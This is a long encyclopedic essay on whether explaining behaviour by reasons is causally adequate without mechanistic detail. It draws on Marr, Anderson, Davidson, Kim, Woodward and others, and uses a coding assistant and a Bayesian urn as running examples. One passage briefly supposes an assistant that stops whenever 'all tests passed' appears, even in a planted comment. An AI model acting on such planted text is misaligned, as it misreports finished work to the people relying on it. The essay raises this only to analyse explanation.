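# Whether explaining behaviour by reasons can be causally adequate without the mechanism

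## What it means to explain behaviour by reasons

People usually explain what someone did by giving the person's reasons. For example, they might say that a doctor ended a treatment because a blood test showed that the infection had gone. Many people now explain artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the same way, as when a programmer says that a coding assistant stopped "because the evidence showed the task was finished". Such explanations describe what information the person or system had and what it was trying to achieve, but not the neurons, circuits or program code involved. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether these explanations state causes, and whether they are incomplete without a description of the mechanism.

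A *rational-level explanation* explains behaviour by what a system should conclude, or does conclude, from its inputs, given its goals. A *mechanistic explanation* explains behaviour by the parts inside a system, what they do and how they are organised. The psychologists Chater and Oaksford (1999) made nearly the same distinction in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*. They called an explanation "mechanistic" if it analyses internal causal structure and "purposive" if it identifies the problem that something solves, as when a biologist says that the heart pumps blood or that a nest shelters eggs. They thought the two kinds of explanation complement each other, but that cognitive science had focused so heavily on mechanisms that the mind had come to look like a collection of arbitrary parts with arbitrary limits.

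According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a request for a mechanism can be a request for a causal history or for the working parts and their arrangement. Asking how children develop the capacity to remember episodes of their lives is a request of the first kind, and asking how people store such a memory is one of the second. Arrangement matters because a mechanism is more than the sum of its parts. A heap of sand weighs the same however its grains are shuffled, but a clock with its wheels shuffled does not keep time.

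Much of the current interest in the question comes from language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and gives a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly the units of its artificial neural network affect one another. Training automatically adjusts these numbers, at first so that the model predicts existing text better and later, usually, so that its answers earn high scores. Engineers therefore choose the objective, but they do not write the procedure that the finished weights carry out. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) write in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that computer scientists have built systems they do not understand.

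### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose a coding assistant runs a program's tests, they all pass, and the assistant stops. A programmer who says it stopped because the evidence showed the task was finished may be claiming any of the following.

- *The assistant should conclude that the task is finished.* This concerns only the relation between evidence and conclusion. It would be just as true if the assistant had stopped because its time ran out.
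- *The assistant did conclude that the task was finished,* and stopped on that account. This concerns something that happened in the system on that occasion.
- *Training or selection made the assistant behave as if it concluded that the task was finished.* This concerns the system's history. Perhaps stopping after passed tests earned high scores in training, and the habit stuck.

None of these three claims guarantees the others. An assistant with the right training history might stop whenever the words "all tests passed" appear in its input, even in a planted comment. In that case the evidence would give it no reason to stop, but the claim about training would still be correct. The claims also need different kinds of evidence. A probability calculation can settle what the assistant should conclude, and training records bear on how it came to behave as it does, but neither is enough to establish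 what it concluded on a particular occasion.

Philosophers of human action also distinguish normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which a person acts (*Reasons for Action*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). If a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, that is a normative reason for a finance minister to introduce it, and it may also be the minister's motivating reason. But a corrupt minister may introduce the same tax because it will help a spouse's low-sugar drinks company. Since the policy is the same in both cases, checking whether it is good would not show which minister is corrupt.

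### Marr's three levels

A scheme from vision research helps to place these claims. In 1982 the computational neuroscientist David Marr proposed that understanding an information-processing system requires studying it at three levels. Ku and colleagues have since applied these levels to language models. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution is. The algorithmic level covers the representations the system uses and the steps it takes from input to output. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. One of Marr's examples is a cash register, which adds prices. It may represent them in decimal or binary and add them by carrying digits from column to column, and either version can run on metal wheels or transistors.

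The computational level covers both what a system computes and why. The cash register adds rather than multiplies because, in shopping, buying nothing should cost nothing and the order in which goods reach the till should not affect the bill. In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, the philosophers Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue that most commentators have attended to the "what" and neglected the "why", which requires looking outside the system at its surroundings. Their example is a network in the brainstem that helps to control eye movements. It receives signals that encode the eye's velocity and integrates them to produce signals that encode its position. Integration is the right operation because the distance the eye travels is the integral of its velocity over time. A network that factorised numbers instead would send the eye to the wrong place. How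 neurons manage to integrate is a question for the other two levels.

Rational-level explanations belong to the computational level, but explanations at that level could use the same equation to make different claims. Bechtel and Shagrir point out that Marr wanted to describe, in idealised form, the function a system actually computes, whereas psychologists who model the mind with probability theory describe the function it *should* compute and then assume that the real system comes close. Ku and colleagues begin their computational-level analysis of language models with the training objective, which also brings in the system's history.

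### Rational analysis

Around 1990, the psychologist John Anderson turned this style of explanation into a procedure he named *rational analysis*, which derives behaviour by working out the best solution to a task, given the environment and resource limits. In Anderson's *Is human cognition adaptive?* (online 2011), the predictions come from the statistics of the environment rather than from an assumed structure of the mind. Chater and Oaksford work through the method's six steps for human memory.

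1. *Specify the system's goals.* A memory should be as easy to retrieve as it is likely to be needed.
2. *Model the environment.* Someone who read a fact about Iraq one sentence ago will probably need it in the next sentence, and someone who last read about Iraq several days ago probably will not.
3. *Assume as little as possible about computational limits.* Anderson supposed that people search their memories one item at a time, at a fixed cost C for each item.
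4. *Derive the optimal behaviour.* If p is the probability that an item is needed and G is the gain from retrieving it, the search should stop once pG is less than C.
5. *Compare the result with data.* With the context held constant, Anderson's model implies that p falls with the time t since the item's last use as p = A·t^(−k), where A and k are constants: quickly at first, then ever more slowly. Recall should decline along a similar curve.
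6. *Refine the theory and repeat.*

These steps don't require people to work out p, G or C. In *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, Chater and Oaksford (2000) treat the optimal solution as a tool for the theorist, not as something in people's minds. Aerodynamics helps explain why birds can fly, though birds don't know any aerodynamics. Similarly, a crude rule of thumb can serve people well if it comes close to the optimum in the situations they usually meet. Rational analysis is neutral on whether people acquired the rule through their genes or through learning. Chater and Oaksford also accept that a full explanation of behaviour needs an account of the algorithms.

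A rational analysis model can fit the data without establishing how people's actual behaviour depends on the environment. The philosopher Reijula, in *How could a rational analysis model explain?*, lists three kinds of dependence that a model might capture: of a whole system on its parts, of behaviour on the environment, and of *optimal* behaviour on the environment. Rational analysis deliberately leaves the parts aside. To show that behaviour depends on the environment as the model implies, researchers would have to test people across a range of environments, and Reijula finds that they rarely do. Many models therefore support only statements about what the best behaviour would be. People's success at a task does not show that they behave as the model predicts either, because, as Chater and Oaksford conceded in 1999, some problems have several good solutions that look nothing like one another.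 For example, two routes through the same set of cities can be almost equally short and visit them in very different orders.

### Interventions

To learn whether the test report made the coding assistant stop, somebody could alter the report and see what happens, provided that the alteration is of the right kind. An *intervention* is a change made to one factor in such a way that any effect on the outcome must come through that factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for a change to a factor X that is meant to reveal X's effect on an outcome Y:

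- The change alone fixes the value of X and cuts X off from its usual causes.
- It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- Whatever brings the change about does not affect Y by such a route either.
- All other causes of Y stay as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from the change through X to Y.

A drug trial without a placebo can fail because the treatment may affect recovery by a route that bypasses the drug's own action. Receiving a pill may raise patients' hopes and speed their recovery even if the drug does nothing. Replacing a passed test report with a failed one could fail in the same way if the failed report were so long that it used up the assistant's remaining time.

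Setting a factor is different from observing it. Low air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. Someone who sees the needle drop should therefore expect bad weather, but someone who pushes it down with a finger learns nothing about the weather. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, P(storm | reading) differs from P(storm), but P(storm | do(reading)) is equal to P(storm).

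Two causal models can predict the same observations but different results from an intervention. Let Y = aX + U, where U stands for everything besides X that affects Y. One model adds the equation Z = bX + cY + V, in which Y is a cause of Z. A rival model adds Z = dX + W, in which it is not. If d = b + ac and W = cU + V, both models have exactly the same solutions for X, Y and Z, so no record of past values, however long, can distinguish them. Their predictions differ only when someone intervenes to set Y. The first model then predicts that Z will change, and the rival predicts that it will not.

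### Two devices and an urn

In one example, urn A contains 70% red balls and urn B contains 30%; the rest are black. An experimenter tosses a coin to choose an urn and draws four balls from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Three are red and one is black. How probable is it that they came from urn A?

Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the answer. The *prior* is belief before the evidence, which here means even odds. The *likelihood* is how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence, and the *posterior* is belief after it. In terms of odds, the rule is:

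posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood under A ÷ likelihood under B)

A red ball is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as probable from urn A as from urn B, and a black ball is 3/7 times as probable. Three reds and a black therefore give a ratio of (7/3)³ × (3/7) = (7/3)², about 5.4. With an even prior, the odds for urn A are about 5.4 to 1, a probability of about 0.84. Each black ball cancels one red ball, so only the difference between the number of reds and the number of blacks matters.

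Two devices, a calculator and a counter, receive the draws and a signal giving the odds with which the experimenter chooses the urn. The calculator takes its prior from the signal, multiplies by the likelihoods and displays the posterior. The counter stores only the number of red draws minus the number of black draws, and looks up its answer in a fixed table, which gives 0.50 for a difference of 0, 0.70 for 1, 0.84 for 2, and so on in both directions. The counter does not use the signal. As long as the signal gives even odds and the table is long enough, the two devices agree on every possible sequence of draws.

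Now the experimenter changes the signal so that urn A is nine times as likely as urn B before any balls are drawn. To intervene on the prior alone, the experimenter has to keep the draws fixed, because actually favouring urn A would tend to produce more red balls, which would also affect the answer. With the same four draws, the calculator multiplies 9 by 5.4, gets odds of about 49 to 1 and changes the answer to 0.98, while the counter gives the same answer as before.

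| Draws | Both devices, even odds | Calculator, 9 to 1 for A | Counter, 9 to 1 for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 red | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 3 red, 1 black | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 2 red, 2 black | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 red, 3 black | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.16 |

With one red and three black balls the devices even disagree about which urn is the likelier.

Before the change, the same rational-level explanation applied to both devices, namely that each answered 0.84 because the draws favoured urn A by 5.4 to 1. The explanation was right that the draws made the difference. If the black ball had been red, both devices would have shown 0.97, and if the same balls had come in another order, neither answer would have changed. Anyone who knew Bayes' rule and the contents of the urns could have predicted this without opening either case. But the explanation did not show that the prior was a cause of the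 calculator's answer and not of the counter's. It also left out everything that depends on the devices' parts. For example, a fault that turned the counter's stored 2 into −2 would bring its answer down to 0.16, and nobody could foresee that without knowing that the counter stores such a number.

Here too, one of the three claims can be true of a device when another is false. After the signal changes, both devices should conclude 0.98, but only the calculator does, by combining a prior with evidence. It is less clear whether the counter ever concluded anything, since its answers follow the evidence but no step inside it compares the two urns. The claim about history could still be true of the counter. An engineer may have worked out its table with Bayes' rule, or trial and error may have kept whichever table won the most bets while the urn was chosen by coin toss.

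An explanation of a behaviour is *causally adequate* if it gives enough of the behaviour's causes to explain it, and how much is enough is disputed. According to *interventionism*, a causal explanation shows how the outcome would change under interventions on the factors it cites. By that standard, the shared explanation does well on the draws but badly on the prior. Many philosophers who favour mechanisms would also ask for the stored number and the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that how much detail an explanation needs is "hotly debated" even among them.

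## Arguments over whether reasons are causes

In the 1950s and 1960s the philosophers William Dray and Carl Hempel disagreed about how historians explain what people did. Dray held that a historian explains an action by showing that it was appropriate in the agent's situation. As an argument, such an explanation has three lines:

- The agent was in a situation of kind C.
- In a situation of kind C, the thing to do is x.
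- Therefore, the agent did x.

Hempel objected that the last line does not follow. The first two lines support only the conclusion that x was the thing to do, and people often fail to do what they should. Hempel replaced the norm in the second line with two statements of fact, that the agent was rational and that any rational agent in a situation of kind C will probably do x.

In the coding assistant's case, Dray's first two lines establish only that it should have stopped. Hempel's version adds that the assistant usually does what its evidence supports, a claim about its behaviour that could be false.

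Donald Davidson agreed with Hempel that explanations by reasons resemble other explanations, but doubted that the premise about rationality could support them. If rationality is a character trait, some people lack it and everyone has lapses, yet irrational people also act for reasons, and others can say what those reasons were. If "rational" means only that the agent acted on the relevant beliefs and desires this time, the supposed law is true by definition, so no observation could count against it. The factual content of the explanation then lies in what the agent believed and wanted.

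### Davidson's "because"

When Davidson published "Actions, Reasons and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that they thought even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not give a cause of the kneeling. Davidson did the most to overturn that consensus. Kietzmann (2022) reports that philosophers have mostly regarded the debate as a victory for *causalism*, the view that explanations by reasons are causal explanations, though some still dissent.

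1. To give someone's reason for an action is to identify something the person wanted or valued and a belief that the action would serve it. Davidson called this pair the *primary reason*.
2. The pair shows what there was to be said for the action from the agent's point of view.
3. However, a person can have such a pair and perform the action without acting for that reason. A man may want to lose weight, believe that exercise would help and go to the gym, but go only because a friend will be there.
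4. The wish to lose weight makes going to the gym equally reasonable whether or not the man went for that reason. Its reasonableness therefore cannot be what distinguishes "he wanted to lose weight *and* he exercised" from "he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight".
5. A causal connection would distinguish them, and Davidson knew of no other satisfactory account. The primary reason for an action is therefore its cause.

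The last step is a challenge more than a proof, because somebody might still find another account of "because". Davidson's opponents at the time, though, argued that causation could not be the right account. One of their arguments began from David Hume's principle that a cause and its effect are logically independent. Wanting to turn on the light seems to be connected with turning it on by the meaning of "want", so the wanting could not be the cause. Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, while causal connections hold between the events themselves. If A caused B, then "the cause of B caused B" is true by logic alone, but A still caused B. Sayre-McCord (1989), in *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*, argues further that Hume's principle does not apply to things defined by what they do, such as beliefs and desires, which can therefore be connected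 with actions both by definition and causally.

Another argument was that causes require laws, and no law connects reasons with actions. Threatened people, for example, do not always do as they are told. Davidson answered that a causal claim implies only that *some* law covers the two events under *some* description. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody would look for a law connecting events on page 5 with events on page 13. The laws physicists would need to predict the damage would not contain the terms "hurricane" or "catastrophe" either. Davidson thought the laws behind actions might likewise be stated entirely in the terms of neurology, chemistry or physics.

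This did not make the vocabulary of reasons unnecessary. Davidson imagined an artificial man, Art, whose builders know all the physics of his brain. Art says "That's a whale" whenever something whale-shaped appears. To find out what he means, the builders would still have to learn what he would say if told that the thing was not a mammal, what he means by "mammal", and so on. They would be interpreting him as people interpret one another.

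Causation is not sufficient for acting on a reason, however. In another of Davidson's examples, a man wants to break a pot and stamps on the floor, believing that this will break it. The stamping doesn't affect the pot, but the noise makes a bystander swear. Offended, the man swings round and accidentally knocks the pot over. His desire and belief caused him to break the pot, but he did not break it for that reason. Davidson concluded that reasons must cause actions in the right way, but he could not define what that way is. A causalist therefore has to consider how a reason causes an action as well as whether it does, although the intermediate steps might be further thoughts and decisions and need not be described in terms of neurons.

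### Accounts that do without causes

Anti-causalists usually hold that an explanation by reasons makes behaviour intelligible by fitting it into a pattern of aims and beliefs. Sayre-McCord describes two difficulties for this view. First, several patterns may fit the same behaviour. Suppose an art critic praises a mediocre work by his own son. He might have liked it whoever had made it, love might have blinded him to its faults, or he might know its faults and want to sell it so that he can stop supporting his son. Each story fits everything the critic has done, but they cannot all be true. Second, a pattern can be found for anything. We could say that a rock "wants" to please people and "believes" that the best way is to lie still.

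In *Free Will and Action Explanation*, Scott Sehon defends an account meant to avoid such results. On this view, people's actions are directed at goals, and explaining an action means identifying its goal, without any claim about what caused it. A good explanation has to meet three tests. The behaviour must be an appropriate way to reach the goal, given the agent's circumstances and beliefs. The goal must be of value to the agent. The third test is counterfactual and requires that, other things equal, the agent would have behaved differently if reaching the goal had required different behaviour.

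In a case from Davidson, someone poisons Charles, who is in pain, both to spare him the pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may be wrong about which motive led to the act. (Psychologists have since found that people do misreport their reasons.) On Sehon's account, we identify the goal by asking what the poisoner would have done in other circumstances. If the poisoner would instead have given Charles a drug that stopped the pain without killing him, had one been available, then the goal was to relieve pain.

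This is a real answer to Davidson, since it distinguishes the two motives by more than how well each justifies the act. But it faces a problem if each motive was strong enough by itself. Without the concern for Charles's pain, the poisoner would have acted from the other motive, and vice versa. The counterfactuals then support neither motive over the other, even if the poisoner acted from only one. A causalist can at least say that the answer depends on which motive led to the decision, though finding that out may require evidence about what happened in between. A second problem comes from Sayre-McCord's example of a hollow tin-foil man whom somebody on a roof moves with magnets. If the operator is attentive enough, the tin man also passes the counterfactual test, since he will walk round the obstacle if his way to the door is blocked. Yet the purpose belongs to the operator, and it is natural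 to explain why by mentioning what produces the movements.

O'Brien (2018) argues in *Action explanation and its presuppositions* that when people ask for someone's reasons and receive an answer, the rational features of the agent's psychological states explain the action, while the causal features are only presupposed. Explanations by reasons would be causal explanations only if the causal features helped explain the action too. In the case of Charles, her view would mean that "to save him pain" explains the poisoning by showing what the poisoner saw in it, and takes for granted that the poisoner acted on this motive. Even if O'Brien is right about which features explain, the answer is wrong if the presupposition is false, so checking the answer still requires causal evidence.

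Part of the disagreement concerns the word "cause". Sehon argued in an earlier book that common-sense psychology would be reducible to physical science if its explanations were causal, and he denied that it is reducible. Stoutland replies in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation* that many of these explanations are causal, but in a different sense from explanations in physics. Interventionism provides one such sense, in which a cause is a factor whose alteration would alter the outcome. In that sense, Sehon's counterfactuals about what the poisoner would have done come very close to causal claims, and testing them would take the same experiments. Every side must still meet Davidson's challenge, which Fritts describes in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations* as connecting an agent's reasons with what she actually does as well as with what she ought to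 do. Fritts offers a non-causal account meant to meet that challenge.

### How "should" can explain "did"

The urn example shows why the word "should" causes trouble. When the signal came to favour urn A, both the calculator and the counter should have changed their answers, but only the calculator did. The same norm applied to both, so it cannot explain the difference. More generally, norms don't cause anything. They have no place or time, and nobody can switch one off to see what happens.

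One response is that norms affect behaviour through agents' beliefs. Davidson observed that your stepping on my toes neither explains nor justifies my stepping on yours unless I believe you did it, and that the belief explains my action even if it is false. On this view, the agent's taking something to be a reason causes the action, whether or not it really was one.

Grüne-Yanoff (2008), in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, supports this separation with cases in which people's bad reasoning still explains what they do. In an experiment by Wason and Shapiro, people saw four cards showing A, B, 2 and 3, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They had to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with an A has an even number on the other side. The right choice is A and 3, because an A behind the 3 would break the rule. Most people picked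 only the A. A simple explanation, which does not make the choice reasonable, is that they infer "even number" from "A" but do not infer "no A" from "odd number".

Another of Grüne-Yanoff's cases concerns villages in southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The share of mothers who never breastfed differed by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and infant deaths varied with it. Most women seem to have followed local custom, although they could have seen that infants died less often elsewhere. Imitation explains their behaviour, even though nobody would recommend it as a way to decide how to feed a child.

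Davidson and others have held that people can attribute beliefs and desires only to an agent who is largely rational. The card experiment is compatible with that view, since someone who misses the 3 may reason well about most other things. But it refutes the stronger claim that every explanation of an action must present the action as what the agent ought to have done. An explainer who first works out the ideal response, as in rational analysis, therefore always needs separate evidence that the agent actually responded that way.

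A second response treats the norm as a description of a disposition. Just as sugar is disposed to dissolve in water, a rational system is disposed to do what its reasons support, and that disposition, or whatever underlies it, is a cause. This works well for the calculator, which is disposed to multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, but less well for people. The philosopher Jason Bridges objects that people do not and could not have the dispositions such accounts require. Davidson's observation that people do only a tiny fraction of the things they have some reason to do supports this objection. His example was adultery, which people commit far less often than they desire it. The disposition could be weakened to a slight tendency, but that would explain an action about as poorly as "that happens now and then" explains four heads in a row. Bridges proposes instead that explanations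 by reasons get their force from their connection with deliberation, which would allow them to be both normative and causal.

Fred Dretske argued that norms can help explain behaviour through an agent's history. He distinguished a *triggering cause*, which sets off a behaviour now, from a *structuring cause*, which made the system such that this trigger produces this behaviour. When someone turns a car's ignition key and a bomb goes off, turning the key is the triggering cause, and the earlier wiring of the bomb to the ignition is the structuring cause. Learning can also be a structuring cause. A jay that eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and vomits will afterwards avoid butterflies that look like it. The sight of the wings triggers the avoidance, and the jay's brain connects the two because such wings went with poison. So the fact that jays should not eat monarchs helps to explain why this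 jay avoids them.

The account fits the claim that training made a coding assistant behave as if it had concluded that the task was finished. For both the jay and the assistant, the structuring cause explains why the habit exists, but not whether a particular act is sensible. The jay will avoid a harmless butterfly that looks like a monarch, although it has no good reason to.

Optimality can show which behaviour is best without any claim about causes, but using it to explain what somebody did requires one. Some explanations of events do seem to be purely mathematical. In an example by the philosopher Marc Lange, a mother fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children, without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by three. Anderson's rule for memory search also has a mathematical part, which is that the more effort searching takes, the sooner it is best to stop. But a person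 can search for longer than is best, whereas the mother cannot succeed whatever she tries. The rule therefore explains what a person did only if learning, evolution or deliberation keeps the person's behaviour close to the best, which is a causal claim.

### The exclusion argument

Suppose Davidson was right that reasons cause actions, and right that the laws behind them mention only physical properties. Sayre-McCord notes a worry that several philosophers raised. If an agent's brain state caused the action because of its physical properties, it is hard to see how the fact that it was also a reason mattered. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into the *exclusion argument*. It exists in several versions, and a common one has these premises:

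1. *Distinctness.* Mental properties, such as intending to raise an arm, are not identical to physical properties. Different brain states can be the same intention.
2. *Dependence.* Mental properties depend on physical ones, so nothing can change mentally without changing physically.
3. *Closure.* Every physical event that has a cause at a given time has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
4. *Exclusion.* If an event has one sufficient cause, nothing distinct from it is also a cause of the event at that time, unless the event is overdetermined, as when two assassins' bullets hit the victim's heart together.
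5. *No general overdetermination.* Arms do not regularly rise in the way that victims of two bullets die.

The rising of an arm is a physical event, so by closure it has a sufficient physical cause, such as the firing of certain neurons. The intention is something other than this cause, by distinctness. Exclusion then implies that the intention is not a cause of the arm's rising, because the case is not like the two bullets. Kim avoided the conclusion that reasons do nothing by giving up the first premise. He held that beliefs and desires are causes because they can be reduced to whatever physical states play their roles. Someone who thinks that reasons are causes and also that they are more than physical states has to reject some other premise. The argument does not depend on brains, since it works equally well with "the assistant concluded that the task was finished" in place of the intention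 and the electrical states of computer chips in place of the neurons.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit accepted much of this but denied that only the property that produces an effect can explain it. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask, and the glass cracks because one molecule strikes it hard enough to break a bond. The boiling also explains the crack, since at that temperature some molecule or other was almost sure to strike that hard. In their terms, the temperature *programs* for the cracking without producing it. An explanation by reasons would likewise be a *program explanation*, because given the intention, some pattern of neural firing or other was going to raise the arm.

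Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, doubts that program explanations are a special kind of explanation. On this account, explanations answer questions of the form "why this rather than that?", and the two explanations of the flask answer slightly different questions. The temperature explains why the flask cracked rather than staying whole, and the molecule explains why it cracked at this spot and moment rather than at another. Both are ordinary causal explanations. The explanation by temperature had seemed redundant because the microscopic one seemed to explain everything it did and more, but this no longer seems true if they answer different questions.

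### Red, scarlet and an overloaded bridge

Stephen Yablo argued against the exclusion premise. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things, and only red things, pecks at a scarlet paint chip. It would be odd to treat the chip's being red and its being scarlet as competing causes, in the way that two bullets could be, since being scarlet is one way of being red. Yablo suggested that a particular brain state is related to an intention in a similar way.

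That removes the rivalry but leaves the question of which description is best, and Yablo's answer was proportionality, the idea that a good cause is described with as much detail as makes a difference to the effect, and no more. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, reports his definition. A property C is proportional to an effect E if two conditions hold:

- If something more general than C had been present without C, E would not have happened.
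- If C had been present without some more specific version of it, E would still have happened.

"Red" passes both tests, because the pigeon would not have pecked at a chip of another colour but would have pecked at a red chip that was not scarlet. "Scarlet" fails the first test because the pigeon would also have pecked at other shades of red, and "coloured" fails the second because it does not peck at blue chips.

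Suppose a bridge fails under any load above 5,000 kg, and it collapses when a lorry weighing 8,356 kg drives onto it. Saying that the load was 8,356 kg is more detailed than saying that it was above 5,000 kg, but the extra detail doesn't help explain why the bridge fell rather than stood, because it would also have fallen under 8,355 kg or 6,000 kg. We can work this out from the limit, but not from the lorry's exact weight alone. The exact weight does matter for other questions, such as how much cargo the driver should have left behind.

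Christian List and Peter Menzies used the same idea to argue against Kim. Suppose that one pattern of neural firing realises someone's intention to raise an arm. If that exact pattern had been absent, a slightly different one would probably have realised the same intention, and the arm would still have risen. If the intention had been absent, the arm would have stayed down. So the intention, rather than the exact pattern, made the difference. As Woodward explains, this result depends on the facts of the case. List and Menzies hold that when the effect is sensitive to how the higher-level state is realised, the higher level is not the right one for explaining it. They also think that a true causal claim at the higher level excludes one at the lower level, which is the reverse of Kim's exclusion. Woodward sees no conflict between the two claims. On interventionist terms he seems right, because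 changing the chip from scarlet to blue changes what the pigeon does. That is enough to make its being scarlet a cause, even if "red" is more informative.

### When proportionality goes too far

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality fails to give its supporters the reason they want for preferring the more general explanation, red, to the more specific one, scarlet. Her target is Woodward's earlier version, which requires changes in the cause to line up with changes in the effect. A causal claim in Woodward's framework relates variables, and each variable needs at least two values. Suppose the cause has only two, scarlet and cyan. Changing the chip from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking, and changing it back restores the pecking. Every change in the cause lines up with a change in the effect, just as it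 does with the values red and not red, so both explanations meet the requirement.

Franklin-Hall argues that it would go much too far to fix this by requiring the values to cover every relevant possibility, which scarlet and cyan do not. The pigeon might also peck if somebody offered it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with electricity, so the explanation that covers the most possibilities is that it pecked because it saw red *or* one of these other things happened. Nearly every event could have come about in several ways, so the best explanation of nearly every event would take this form, and scientists do not explain things like that. The best explanation of why the coding assistant stopped would be that it concluded that the task was finished, or its time ran out, or somebody cut the power. Franklin-Hall says that such explanations induce "explanatory hypoxia". She also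 finds that trading coverage off against stability, meaning how well a causal relation survives changes in the background, does not pick out the explanations scientists give either.

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, answers by appealing to the purpose of explanation, which for interventionists is to identify changes that would have led to a different outcome. If the pigeon pecked because the chip was red, one could have prevented the pecking by changing the colour. An explanation that cites "red or food or tickling" does not identify which of the three to change. Citing red is specific enough to single out one factor and general enough to cover all the ways the pecking depended on it.

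McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, restricts the variables instead. A variable's values must cover every possibility that is live in the context, and no two of them may hold at once. A variable with only the values scarlet and cyan is acceptable in a paint factory that makes only chips of those colours, but not where a chip might have been beige. This rule handles scarlet and cyan well, though it makes the right cause depend on the context. It handles the long list less well. It would put colour and tickling into separate variables, because a pigeon can see red and be tickled at the same time, but it still allows a variable with the values "at least one of these" and "none of these", which cover every possibility and never hold together. To exclude that variable, McDonald needs her further assumption that a variable's values are properties of one type belonging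 to one thing, such as the colours of a chip. That assumption requires an account of what makes several properties a type.

In his own reply, Woodward distinguishes between asking what makes pigeons peck in general and asking why a particular pigeon pecked just now. Tickling belongs in the answer to the general question, but if only the red chip was involved in the particular case, what tickling would have done is arguably irrelevant. This seems the most useful of the replies for explanations by reasons, which usually concern what one agent did on one occasion. But to use it, we must already know which of the possible causes was at work, and we can't learn that from proportionality.

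Franklin-Hall states a more serious limit before her main argument begins. "Red" and "scarlet" describe the same feature more or less finely, whereas a mechanistic explanation adds what happens between cause and effect. A driver can explain a car's acceleration by the pressure on the pedal, and an engineer can add the engine's parts and how they affect one another. Franklin-Hall says that, on the interventionist standard, a well-made explanation of the second kind is always better, since it answers every question that the first does and also covers what would happen if the connection between pedal and acceleration broke down. So even if "red" explains better than "scarlet", that doesn't show whether an explanation by reasons can do without the mechanism.

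Woodward's 2018 paper offers a more promising test, which he calls *conditional irrelevance*. Lower-level details are irrelevant to an effect, given the higher-level factors, if the effect stays the same when interventions hold those factors fixed and the details vary in every way compatible with them. This requires more than that different materials could realise the same higher-level state, because *all* the permitted variations must leave the effect unchanged. *Autonomy generalised* builds on this proposal and allows partial independence, where some lower-level details matter and others don't.

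In the example of the counter and the urn, a fault that flips the sign of the stored number changes the answer even when the draws are held fixed, so the evidence the device received does not make its internal state irrelevant. If the stored number and the table are also held fixed, it no longer matters whether the counter keeps its number on a metal wheel or in a transistor, as long as it can still look up and display the answer. An explanation that cites only what a system should conclude from its inputs leaves out something that affects the outcome whenever the system can go wrong. Citing what the system did conclude can make much of the machinery irrelevant, but only if some internal state actually functions as that conclusion.

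## Arguments over how much mechanism an explanation needs

Suppose a coding assistant did stop because it concluded that its task was finished. Saying so gives a cause, but does not describe anything that happened inside the assistant between the test report and the stop. Philosophers of science disagree about whether this is already an explanation or only the beginning of one. They largely agree about what a mechanistic explanation is, as Povich notes in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, but not about which explanations in psychology are mechanistic, or whether the others explain anything.

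### Answering what-if questions

Interventionists hold that an explanation must correctly show what would have happened if things had been different. It can cite any kind of factor, as long as intervening on that factor makes sense. Woodward (2008), in *Cause and Explanation in Psychiatry*, considers whether explanations that cite self-critical beliefs, low self-esteem or parental abuse compete with those that cite genes and brain chemistry. By the interventionist standard, if making a patient's beliefs less self-critical would relieve the illness, those beliefs are among its causes, whatever the chemistry turns out to be.

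The philosopher Michael Rescorla applied this standard to scientific psychology, with Bayesian models of perception as his main example. The light that reaches the eye usually fits several arrangements of objects. A shaded disc could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. On a Bayesian model, the visual system estimates the arrangement by combining the pattern of light with likelihoods and with priors about things like shape and lighting. The model therefore implies how the estimate would change if the light were different, or if a different past had given the person different priors. Experimenters have tested some of these implications, for example by changing people's expectations about where light comes from. Rescorla held that the model explains what people see even though it does not include neurons.

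Rescorla compared such models with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas without referring to its molecules. He accepted that statistical mechanics, which does describe the molecules, can add to what the law explains, but he held that the law explains something by itself.

Rescorla also argued that some extra detail adds nothing to an explanation. In the case of the bridge that fails under any load above 5,000 kg, the lorry's exact weight does not improve the explanation of the collapse. He also discussed V5, a brain area that responds to visual motion. Stimulating certain cells there changes the velocity a person perceives, so he counted some facts about V5 as part of the explanation of perceived velocity, but not every notable fact about it. On the interventionist standard, a fact about those cells explains what someone perceives only if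 changing it would change the perception.

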